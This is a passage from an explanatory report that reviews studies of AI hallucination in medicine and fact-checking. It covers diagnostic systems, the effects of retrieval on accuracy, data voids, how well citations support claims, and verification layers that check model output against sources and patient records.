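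Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the work for consistency. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

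In the *Science* version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These results are strong evidence that AI can outperform generalists at diagnosis in a simulation. They are weaker evidence about harm, because the accuracy score covers only the final diagnosis, not the treatment plan that would follow. A false statement along the way does not lower the score if the final diagnosis is right. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes.

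### Specialists, generalists or no care

All these results depend on which humans the system is compared with. In Microsoft's study, physicians without reference materials were right in only 22% of the journal cases, according to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The technology site TechCrunch objected, according to the same report, that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The study therefore supports using the system where a generalist would otherwise work alone, but leaves open whether it would improve on a hospital's specialists.

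NOHARM can't settle how models compare with specialists either. Its answer key comes from specialists' ratings, so a model can at best match them, and no separate group of specialists took the test. Such a group would probably lose points too, since reviewers preparing the cases made minor changes to the original specialist's recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases.

For a patient with no access to a doctor, the relevant comparison may be the 37% risk from doing nothing. Even the worst system in NOHARM did better, but doctors wrote the test questions, with the important facts already selected. A patient typing the same question might leave out the drug reaction.

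## Experiments that add retrieved documents

In NOHARM, the medical tools that retrieve documents did best, but the benchmark could not isolate the effect of retrieval. Experiments that give a model the same questions with and without documents come closer to measuring that effect. Adding documents produced large gains in a test of political fact-checking, but in medicine ordinary retrieval often left answers no better or slightly worse.

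### Six steps and their errors

Retrieval software searches with either the user's own words or a query the model writes to improve on them. If the model bases its query on a wrong guess, the search will look for the wrong evidence. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a child's case in which the model first suspected parvovirus B19. The search followed that guess and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

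The system then searches a collection, such as the live web or a hospital's guidelines. If the collection has no good document on the subject, the later steps cannot supply one. If it contains false documents, the search may return those.

Next, the system ranks the results and passes the top few to the model. Many systems convert the query and each passage into a list of numbers, then rank the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. A closely matching passage is usually on the same topic, but it may not contain the answer. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the system that Kim, Sohn and colleagues tested retrieved passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and one model used them in its answer.

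In the fourth step, the model selects which passages to use, and it may rely on an irrelevant one or ignore a useful one. In the fifth, it writes the answer and may read too much into a passage. For example, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined which doses were safe.

Finally, the model attaches citations. A link may lead to a page that doesn't support the statement, a copy of the original article, or a page that doesn't exist. When Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools, it found invented links and links to copied articles.

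### PolitiFact claims under four conditions

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The main comparison used 6,137 claims. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer that it had too little information.

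The score, macro F1, averages the F1 scores for the six ratings with equal weight, so a program can't do well by always giving the most common rating. One that always answered "False" would be right about 31% of the time, more often than GPT-4o was from memory (27%). But its macro F1 would be only 0.08, compared with GPT-4o's 0.26.

In the first condition, standard models answered without documents. In the second, four reasoning models did the same. In the third, four models had access to web search. In the fourth, all the models received summaries of PolitiFact articles, which software picked from a database of 24,451 by similarity to the claim.

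| Condition | Lowest macro F1 | Highest macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.14 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.32 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Reasoning | 0.27 (o3-mini) | 0.38 (o1) |
| Web search | 0.25 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | 0.76 (GPT-4o Search) |
| Curated fact-checks | 0.38 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.92 (GPT-4o Search) |

The highest score in the last row comes from a model that could also search the web. GPT-4o without search scored 0.90 with the curated summaries.

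The gain from curated documents is less impressive than it looks, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first six for 98% of the claims, so a model could copy the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can match evidence to the correct label, but testing that would require summaries without the verdicts. The experiment shows that models can recognise a claim that someone has already checked and repeat the result. That is useful because old rumours often return, but it doesn't help with new ones.

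Published verdicts probably helped in the web search condition too, because GPT-4o Search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Most of the claims were old by the time of the test, and the researchers did not study breaking news.

Some models failed to use the documents or tools they had. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, chose the right rating for only 41% of claims when given six summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with its search feature on than off, and only 14 of its 6,137 answers contained a link. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about the value of web search, but it shows that a product with a search feature may not use it well.

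The models also misjudged when to abstain. They were supposed to choose "not enough information" when none of the summaries was relevant, but they often gave a rating anyway, and they sometimes abstained when the right summary was there. Searches rarely failed to find a relevant summary in this experiment, but they would fail much more often in a newsroom that checks new claims.

### When reliable sources are scarce

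A subject that reliable sources barely cover is called a data void. Suppose the web has 200 reliable pages and 20 false ones about an event. If a search engine picks ten of them at random, about one will be false on average. With only two reliable pages and the same 20 false ones, about nine of the ten will be false. Real search engines also consider the quality of a site, but that can't help if no reliable page exists.

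NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that chatbots' rate of false claims about the news rose from 18% to 35% in the year many added web search, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The chatbots had also stopped refusing to answer questions, so search may not explain the whole increase.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* examined whether Russian propagandists were manipulating chatbots by flooding the web with false stories. In April 2025, researchers in Britain and Switzerland asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one to allow for chance. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Almost all the Pravda citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. Only four of the 34 answers used the Pravda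 links to support a false claim, but about a third of the other 30 presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

The researchers conclude that data voids are a better explanation than deliberate manipulation. However, propagandists can exploit or create a void, so the two explanations overlap. The researchers wrote some questions to closely match particular Pravda stories, which made searches more likely to find them. The study used only 13 questions, so it is better evidence about the kind of question that leads to bad sources than about how often ordinary users encounter them.

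A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, supports the same mechanism. According to Huo, Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Huo's own test with NewsGuard found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a false story. This doesn't show that the sources caused the failures, since state-aligned sources may be more common in the results when few other sources exist.

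Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks can improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* measures this effect in 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabricated stories. The models correctly rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of the others. Overall, only 3% of answers repeated the falsehood, but another 16% left the reader unable to tell whether the story was true.

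Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which also attract more news coverage, so the fact-checks may not explain all of the 17-point difference. The models used the same vocabulary as published corrections when those were available during training, which suggests that the corrections had some effect. Corrections can therefore improve later chatbots, but not in time for readers who ask about a story on the day it appears.

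Medicine has data voids too. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition they linked to computer screens. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT might suggest it to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Unlike in the planted-detail tests, where the question contained the invented fact, here the user described ordinary symptoms and the chatbot supplied the false diagnosis. Doctors don't publish articles denying diseases they have never heard of, so a search for the name would at first have found only the invented material.

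### Medical questions with and without passages

Kim, Sohn and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 100 real patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question twice, once without retrieved passages and once with 16 of them. The researchers used expert answers to compile 1,924 facts that a good response needed, about ten per question. Eighteen medical experts judged whether each fact was in the passages, which passages the models cited, and whether the answers were accurate and complete.

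Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the needed facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the needed facts. Retrieving more passages increased that share slowly and added more irrelevant text.

GPT-4o then cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages that the search had found, and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. GPT-4o's cited passages covered only 30.6% of the needed facts, and Llama's covered 22.1%. Both models also cited references that were not among the retrieved passages. The researchers checked some of these references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

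The experts judged 68% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62% with it, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Because the experts agreed only moderately with one another about factual accuracy, these results are weak evidence that retrieval made the answers worse, but better evidence that this common design did not bring the improvement its users would expect.

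Retrieval also led models to omit some facts that they had given from memory without it. When the passages contained a needed fact and Llama cited them, it included the fact 57.1% of the time, up from 51.9% without retrieval. When the passages did not contain the fact, the rate fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

The researchers then tried an enhanced system in which the model first wrote out its reasoning to produce a better query, and a filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages. They tested it on a new set of 2,374 medical exam and research questions and 1,278 difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. A revised version of the study includes GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-4o. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

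| Model | Questions, ordinary retrieval | Questions, enhanced | *JAMA* cases, ordinary retrieval | *JAMA* cases, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The enhanced system did better than ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did no better with it than with no documents. GPT-5.4's one-point loss with the enhanced system on the exam and research questions could be due to chance, but its losses with ordinary retrieval are too large to be explained that way.

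Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest that strong models can already answer most of these test questions, so the retrieved passages add little and can still mislead them. The tests rarely include questions that depend on a guideline issued last month, a hospital's own protocol, or a patient's record, where retrieval should help most. Poor results from retrieval on exam questions are therefore not a good reason to withhold a patient's record from a model that has to summarise it.

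The researchers also tried the system on 2,019 skin consultations from Yale New Haven Health System. With enhanced retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B's first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval. But doctors who examined 40 of the cases found that the model had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of them, whether it used ordinary retrieval, enhanced retrieval, or none.

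### Whether cited pages support the answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about whether readers can rely on a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. For example, a real study of a drug in adults might support a sentence about the usual dose but still be a poor basis for treating a child.

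*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits a model's answer to a medical question into statements, then uses a second model to judge whether the cited pages support each one. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

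*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the model judging the sources agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That is good agreement for single statements, but errors accumulate over a whole answer. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of supported statements, each independently, it would fail about 40% of fully supported ten-statement answers. The figure for individual statements is therefore more reliable than the one for whole answers.

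In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran a larger test at Washington University in St. Louis. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its overview cited.

The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of claims, none of the cited pages contained the information. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages contradicted one another. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

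The 11% rate may be too high, because the researchers could not collect the text of most social media pages. If those pages supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also produced false alarms, because forecasts had changed by the time the software saved the page. The checking was reliable. The model's label matched the human label for 98 of 100 sampled claims, and both errors were too lenient.

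Health overviews did better than average, with support for 94.8% of their claims, though the sample contained only 74 of them. Across the full sample, the cited sites were more credible on average than those in the ordinary search results. But the credibility of an overview's sources was barely correlated with how well they supported its claims (0.045). Using more credible websites therefore probably wouldn't stop a model from adding details its sources don't contain.

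Google's 11% is a share of claims, while SourceCheckup's 50% to 90% is a share of answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, which is within SourceCheckup's range.

### Supported and true

SourceCheckup and the Washington University study measured only whether sources supported the statements, so neither gives the share of statements that were false. A claim can be true without support, like the correct blood group that the hospital letter never mentioned, or false despite having support, like the April Fool's story about bees.

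Oumi, an AI company, measured how often Google's AI Overviews were correct and whether the linked pages supported the answers. It found about nine in ten answers correct. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. If 90% of answers are correct, about 40% of all answers are both correct and fully supported by their links. Google objected that the questions came from an OpenAI benchmark that contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Errors in the answer key would affect the accuracy figure more directly than the comparison between answers and links.

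The difference between a true answer and one supported by the documents matters for both uses. A fact-checker can't publish a correct verdict without evidence, so a true but unsupported answer still leaves most of the work to do. If a summary faithfully repeats a mistaken diagnosis, a doctor who checks it against the record won't find the error, because the record contains the same mistake. Checking an answer after the model has written it has the same limit when the checker uses the same faulty documents.

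### When retrieval helps, does nothing or harms

A simple calculation explains why the same documents can help one model and harm another. Suppose a model answers a share *k* of questions correctly from memory. Retrieval corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − k)r − ks

If retrieval corrected 20% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, a model that is right half the time would gain 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time would gain nothing, and one that is right 90% of the time would lose 2.5 points. The 90% model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil, so retrieval helps it only if wrong answers are corrected at more than nine times the rate at which right ones are spoiled.

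This fits the medical results, where the weakest model gained most from enhanced retrieval and the two strongest gained nothing. Filtering out irrelevant passages should lower *s*, and better queries should raise *r*. In the PolitiFact experiment, *k* was low and the documents contained the verdict, so large gains were likely. Retrieval should also help with recent events and individual patients, because a model's training data doesn't include later events or private records.

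The formula leaves out abstention, which matters most in a data void. A model that would have answered "I don't know" from memory may instead retrieve a false page and repeat its claim with a link. Accuracy stays the same because neither response is correct, but the reader now has a false claim that appears to be supported by evidence.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues recommend testing each system against the same model without retrieval, on questions like those the system will face, and repeating the test whenever the model or the document collection changes. On the *JAMA* cases, their enhanced system raised GPT-4o's accuracy by two points but lowered GPT-5.4's by one. A hospital that kept its retrieval system and upgraded only the model could therefore lose the benefit without noticing.

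## Experiments that add a verification layer

A verification layer checks text after the model writes it, whereas retrieval supplies documents beforehand. Some verifiers sample several answers to the same question from the model and check them for disagreement. Others split the answer into individual statements and compare each one with a document.

### Comparing several answers from one model

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023. The software asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness so that the wording of the answers varies, and checks each sentence of one answer against the other answers. In one version, a model decides whether each of the other answers supports the sentence. If only one of five does, the sentence scores 0.8, the share that fail to support it. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a later system that uses repeated answers in the same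 way and scores them with three different methods.

These methods assume that a model will give consistent answers when it has learned a fact and varying answers when it has not. Kalai and colleagues tried a very simple version, which withdraws an answer when two attempts give different answers.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, measures disagreement between whole answers. The software first groups answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1948" and "It opened in 1948" count as one. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

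semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times which year a hospital opened, and it answers 1948 six times, 1952 three times and 1961 once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The system flags or withholds the answer if the entropy is above a cut-off the developer has chosen.

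Both methods detect uncertainty, not falsehood. If the model has learned the wrong year and repeats it ten times, the entropy is 0 and the check misses the error. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, warn that such checks often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong, because some questions have several correct answers.

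### Checking each statement against a source

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for the other approach. A model splits a biography into short statements, each containing one fact. The software finds related passages in Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support each statement:

FActScore = supported statements / all statements

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. Like the earlier Wikipedia-based system, it was used mainly to measure how accurate models were. MiniCheck, from the same year, made routine checking cheaper by training a small model only to decide whether a document supports a sentence. VeriFact applies the approach in hospitals by comparing statements about a patient with that patient's own record, because an encyclopedia doesn't contain facts such as whether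 the patient takes metformin.

Each step can introduce errors. Splitting a sentence may drop a condition, such as "only if the patient is under 65". The search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may misread it. Many systems give separate verdicts for statements that the source contradicts and statements it does not mention.

### What a verifier leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, of which 50 are false. A verifier catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 4% of the 950 true ones. The second column of figures is for a verifier that shares the model's misconceptions and catches only half of the false statements.

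| | Catches 90% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| False statements flagged | 45 | 25 |
| True statements flagged | 38 | 38 |
| All flags | 83 | 63 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 54% | 40% |
| Statements that pass | 917 | 937 |
| False statements among those that pass | 5 (0.5%) | 25 (2.7%) |

The better verifier cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, and the worse one only to 2.7%. A hospital could not tell which one it had by counting flags, because the worse one raises fewer, which could make the notes look more accurate. If the hospital used the verifier to measure the remaining errors, it would find none in either case.

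False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags as the model makes fewer false statements. If 15 of the 1,000 statements were false, close to the rate Asgari and colleagues found in consultation summaries, only about a quarter of the better verifier's flags would be correct.

False alarms can do harm if no person reviews the flags. If the software deletes every flagged statement, it removes 38 true ones, and one of them could record an allergy. If a model rewrites the flagged statements instead, it may make a true one false.

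### Detecting false answers to medical questions

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models detect errors by pairing correct answers to 10,000 medical research questions with false ones. A model wrote each false answer after being given the correct answer and the source passage. Three other models then tried to pick the more accurate answer in each pair. A false answer counted as "hard" if all three picked it.

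Models then judged whether a given answer was a hallucination. The table gives their F1 scores with and without the source passage.

| Model | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, hard answers | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Nine smaller general models, average | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Four medical models, average | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Without the passage, every model except GPT-4o scored below 0.67, the F1 a program would get by flagging every answer on a test where half the answers are false. Some of the lowest scores on hard answers result from the test's design, because the three models used to select those answers were also tested.

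Supplying the relevant source passage helped all but one of the 14 models, so a checker with the right source is much better than one that relies on memory. A real system would first have to find that passage. Allowing GPT-4o to answer "not sure" raised its F1 from 0.74 to 0.80, but it then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers, and someone else would have to check the rest.

The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The test is still in use, and *Medmarks* (2026) includes it in a larger set of medical benchmarks.

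### How CHECK reached 0.3%

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report that their system, CHECK, reduced a model's hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3%. Most of the reduction came from giving the model better documents, not from catching its errors. Llama 3.3 70B answered 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials, with one of three kinds of source material, then judged its own answers against a curated database.

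| What the model received | Supported | Contradicted | Not covered by the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial title only | 38% | 31% | 29% |
| Full trial record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% |
| Curated summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% |

The judge found the remaining answers both supported and contradicted. A model with only a trial's title has to guess most of the details, so 31% is very easy to improve on. The full record alone reduced the rate to 3.6%. The summaries probably also matched the judge's database more closely than the full records did, which would favour answers based on the summaries.

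CHECK also has a classifier that needs no database. It uses the probabilities that several models assign to each next token, on the theory that these are stable for facts and vary for made-up claims. Given a false answer and a true one, each picked at random, it assigns the false one a higher risk score about 95% of the time. But the true answers in its training data came mostly from the model with the summaries, and the false ones mostly from the model with only titles, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise answers written without a source.

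The classifier performed about as well on other medical benchmarks, so this can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers used its risk scores to decide which of GPT-4o's answers needed more work, the model's score on US medical licensing exam questions rose by 5 percentage points to 92.1%. This result is more modest than the fall to 0.3%, but it is better evidence for verification.

When the database and the classifier disagree, CHECK sends the answer to a person. For instance, if the classifier labels an answer safe but the database contradicts it, the model may have learned a falsehood from its training data.

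### Checking discharge summaries against patient records

In *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for discharge summaries. It turns each patient's record into a graph that links diagnoses, drugs and test results. For each sentence of the summary, it retrieves the related part of the graph, and a model grades the evidence from strong support to direct contradiction.

The researchers took real summaries from a Boston hospital and used a model to insert errors, such as changing an aspirin dose from 81 mg to 325 mg. They used data from 200 patients to train a detector based on the open model Qwen3-14B, then tested it on 50 other patients, whose summaries contained 1,103 sentences. The detector caught 90.9% of the errors that contradicted the record, up from 43.0% before training, and 76.5% of its flags for such errors were correct.

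When the test also included claims that the record simply didn't support, CuraView's recall was 83.5% and its precision 81.2%. Two systems without a graph had similar recall but precision of only 50% to 52%. Ye and colleagues credit the graph for much of this advantage, but those two systems used Qwen3-Plus, a model that hadn't been trained for this task. With the same model, CuraView's precision was only 54.4%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from training the detector on planted errors like those in the test.

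The detector's performance on natural errors is uncertain. Ye and colleagues ran it on 25 summaries by Meditron-7B, a small medical model, and it flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%). It labelled 38 of the 45 as invented facts, the type it had identified worst in testing, with an F1 of 0.11. No physician reviewed the flags, so they may include false alarms as well as real hallucinations.

In one such false alarm, the detector flagged a true statement that a dehydrated patient had received an intravenous infusion, because the structured record of procedures didn't list the infusion. The discharge instructions implied the treatment, but a system that requires an explicit entry will flag any treatment the staff didn't enter.

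### Cardiology answers checked by people

Most of these experiments relied on a model to mark the answers or create the labels. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) instead audited every claim that their verifier flagged. They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, 100 of them based on real patients. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that the passages seemed to refute, up to three times. They tested four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

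The verifier flagged 606 claims in the first round, and fewer than half of them were hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

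Anyone who trusted the verifier would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were. Its precision was 44.7% when it searched large sections of all four guidelines, and 50.6% when it searched small passages from the section relevant to the question.

A physician reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were false. That is about 450 claims, more than the 284 that the verifier caught. By this estimate, the verifier caught about 39% of the false claims, although the small sample leaves a range of roughly 23% to 75%.

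All five errors were small changes to real guidance. Two gave a threshold for a rapid heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another overstated the strength of a recommendation. Most of the errors the verifier caught were similar, and only about a tenth cited a guideline for something it doesn't contain.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers still contained genuine errors, a reduction of "roughly an order of magnitude". They get this reduction by comparing 284 false claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end. Those answers contained 49 false claims, so the number of false claims fell by about 83%. The 1.7% also excludes errors the verifier had accepted. If each of those were in a different answer, they would affect nearly a quarter of the answers.

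Correction itself caused 17 of the 49 remaining errors. The 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, because several searches and runs often flagged the same one. Rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations and weakened eight others into claims that were easier to defend. The verifier also refuted 75 distinct claims that were correct, and rewriting made 15 of them wrong. An answer could also pass the final check because the rewritten claim had become too vague to refute.

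A single run flagged between 36% and 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so some runs may have missed an error because their answer didn't contain it. Repeating the check costs less than two cents per final answer, but each repetition adds false alarms.

### How far two verifiers agreed

Masimov and colleagues gave 906 of the verifier's decisions to a second judge, GPT-5.4, with the same passages. The two models agreed on 74.2% of them, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.505. The people who labelled claims for FEVER and AVeriTeC had higher kappas, although the tasks differ.

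The second judge confirmed 234 of the 284 genuine hallucinations. But it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had wrongly flagged. Acting only when both models objected would have raised the system's precision from 47% to 61%, but lost 50 of the hallucinations it had caught.

The second verifier refuted 48% of the correct claims that the first had wrongly flagged, but only 11 of 300 claims that the first had accepted. If the two models made mistakes independently, the second would rarely refute a correct claim, even one that the first had flagged. The passages for the wrongly flagged claims may have been misleading or hard to interpret, which would explain why a second model given the same passages made many of the same mistakes.

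Disagreement was still useful for deciding which claims a clinician with little time should check first. Three of the 11 accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims in the physician's sample. The audit relied on one clinician to confirm the hallucinations, so it doesn't show how often a second clinician would have disagreed.

### Finding the error and putting it right

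A verifier is more useful if it can mark the wrong words and correct them, as well as detect that a text contains an error. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on these three tasks with HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese. Models inserted the errors, such as the wrong founding year for a band.

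Half of the test texts contained an error, so guessing would score about 50%. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point. On English factual texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% for detection and GPT-5.4 scored 71%, while several smaller models scored below 60%. Marking the exact words that were wrong was harder, with an F1 of 0.73 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Gemini then corrected 86% of the errors it had marked, and GPT-5.4 corrected 64%.

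The models also checked transcripts of AI agents, which plan a task and use tools such as search engines or databases. In one transcript, a database returned an author's identification number as 5, but the agent reported it as 8. A model can catch this error without outside knowledge by carefully comparing two parts of the text, as a doctor compares a summary with a record. The best detection score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, where many models did no better than chance.

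Web search improved the scores of five Qwen3 models more than step-by-step reasoning did. Training on planted errors also helped, but the gains did not reliably carry over to new data. When Qiu and colleagues trained two models on examples from HaluCheck and tested them on other researchers' datasets, the models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent transcripts. This is a reason for caution about CuraView's detector, which also learned from planted errors. A hospital would need to test such a detector on errors from the model it uses.

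A model also judged whether the other models had marked the right words. When Qiu and colleagues replaced this judge with a model from another company, the ranking of the other models hardly changed, but their average F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.32. Model judges may therefore be adequate for comparing verifiers but unreliable for estimating how many errors each would miss.

### When the checker shares the model's mistakes

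Qiu and colleagues found that models that wrote more accurate descriptions of people and things in Chinese were also better at locating errors in Chinese texts, with a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that the two abilities draw on the same knowledge. If so, a model is worst at finding errors on the subjects where it makes the most. Having a different company's model check the output may help, as it did in NOHARM, but models trained on similar text can still learn the same falsehoods.

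Outside evidence can help even when a model checks its own answers. For *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose expected answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given their strongest warning. Without checking, five open models made unsafe recommendations in 90% to 99% of cases. When each model audited its choice with a web search and tried again if it found a problem, the rate fell to between 36% and 41%.

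With the audit, the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, did as well as one with 20 billion and better than one with 120 billion. The search results may therefore have mattered more than the model's own knowledge. But the expected answer was unsafe in every question, so the experiment could not measure how often the auditor would reject a suitable drug, and a drug with a strong warning can still be right for some patients.

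Search results don't help if the model doesn't use them. In one example from Osama and colleagues, GPT-5.3 found that the painkiller rofecoxib had been off the market for years and still chose it as the answer. They did not run the commercial models on the full set, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

Checking can also be done without language models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to compare numbers, dates and negations in a summary with the patient's record. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had an F1 of 0.86. Such rules can't reproduce a chatbot's false information about a drug, and they are suited to catching the shifted thresholds that the cardiology verifier often missed. They are less suited to checking sentences whose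 meaning depends on context.

### Omissions that pass every check

MedHallu counts some incomplete answers as false. In the researchers' example, the question is how penicillin treats strep throat, and the answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria." The statement is true, so a statement-by-statement check would pass it. A small model that judged whole answers caught only 54% of the incomplete ones, compared with 77% of those with fabricated evidence. The 77% figure is rough because only about 50 of the 10,000 false answers had fabricated evidence.

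In NOHARM, most severe errors were omissions. According to Ye and colleagues, Asgari and colleagues also found that omissions were more common than hallucinations in consultation summaries (3.45% compared with 1.47%). In the worked example, a summary could therefore pass with an error rate of 0.5% and still lack the patient's most important diagnosis.

A verifier could look for omissions by splitting the record into statements and checking whether the summary includes each one, but it would also have to identify which facts the next doctor needs. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a system of seven checkers, one of which looks for medical details from the user's question that the answer has left out or distorted. That checker could detect that an answer ignored a pregnancy the patient had mentioned, but not that the model should have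 asked about a pregnancy the patient hadn't mentioned.

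## Experiments with people who rely on the model

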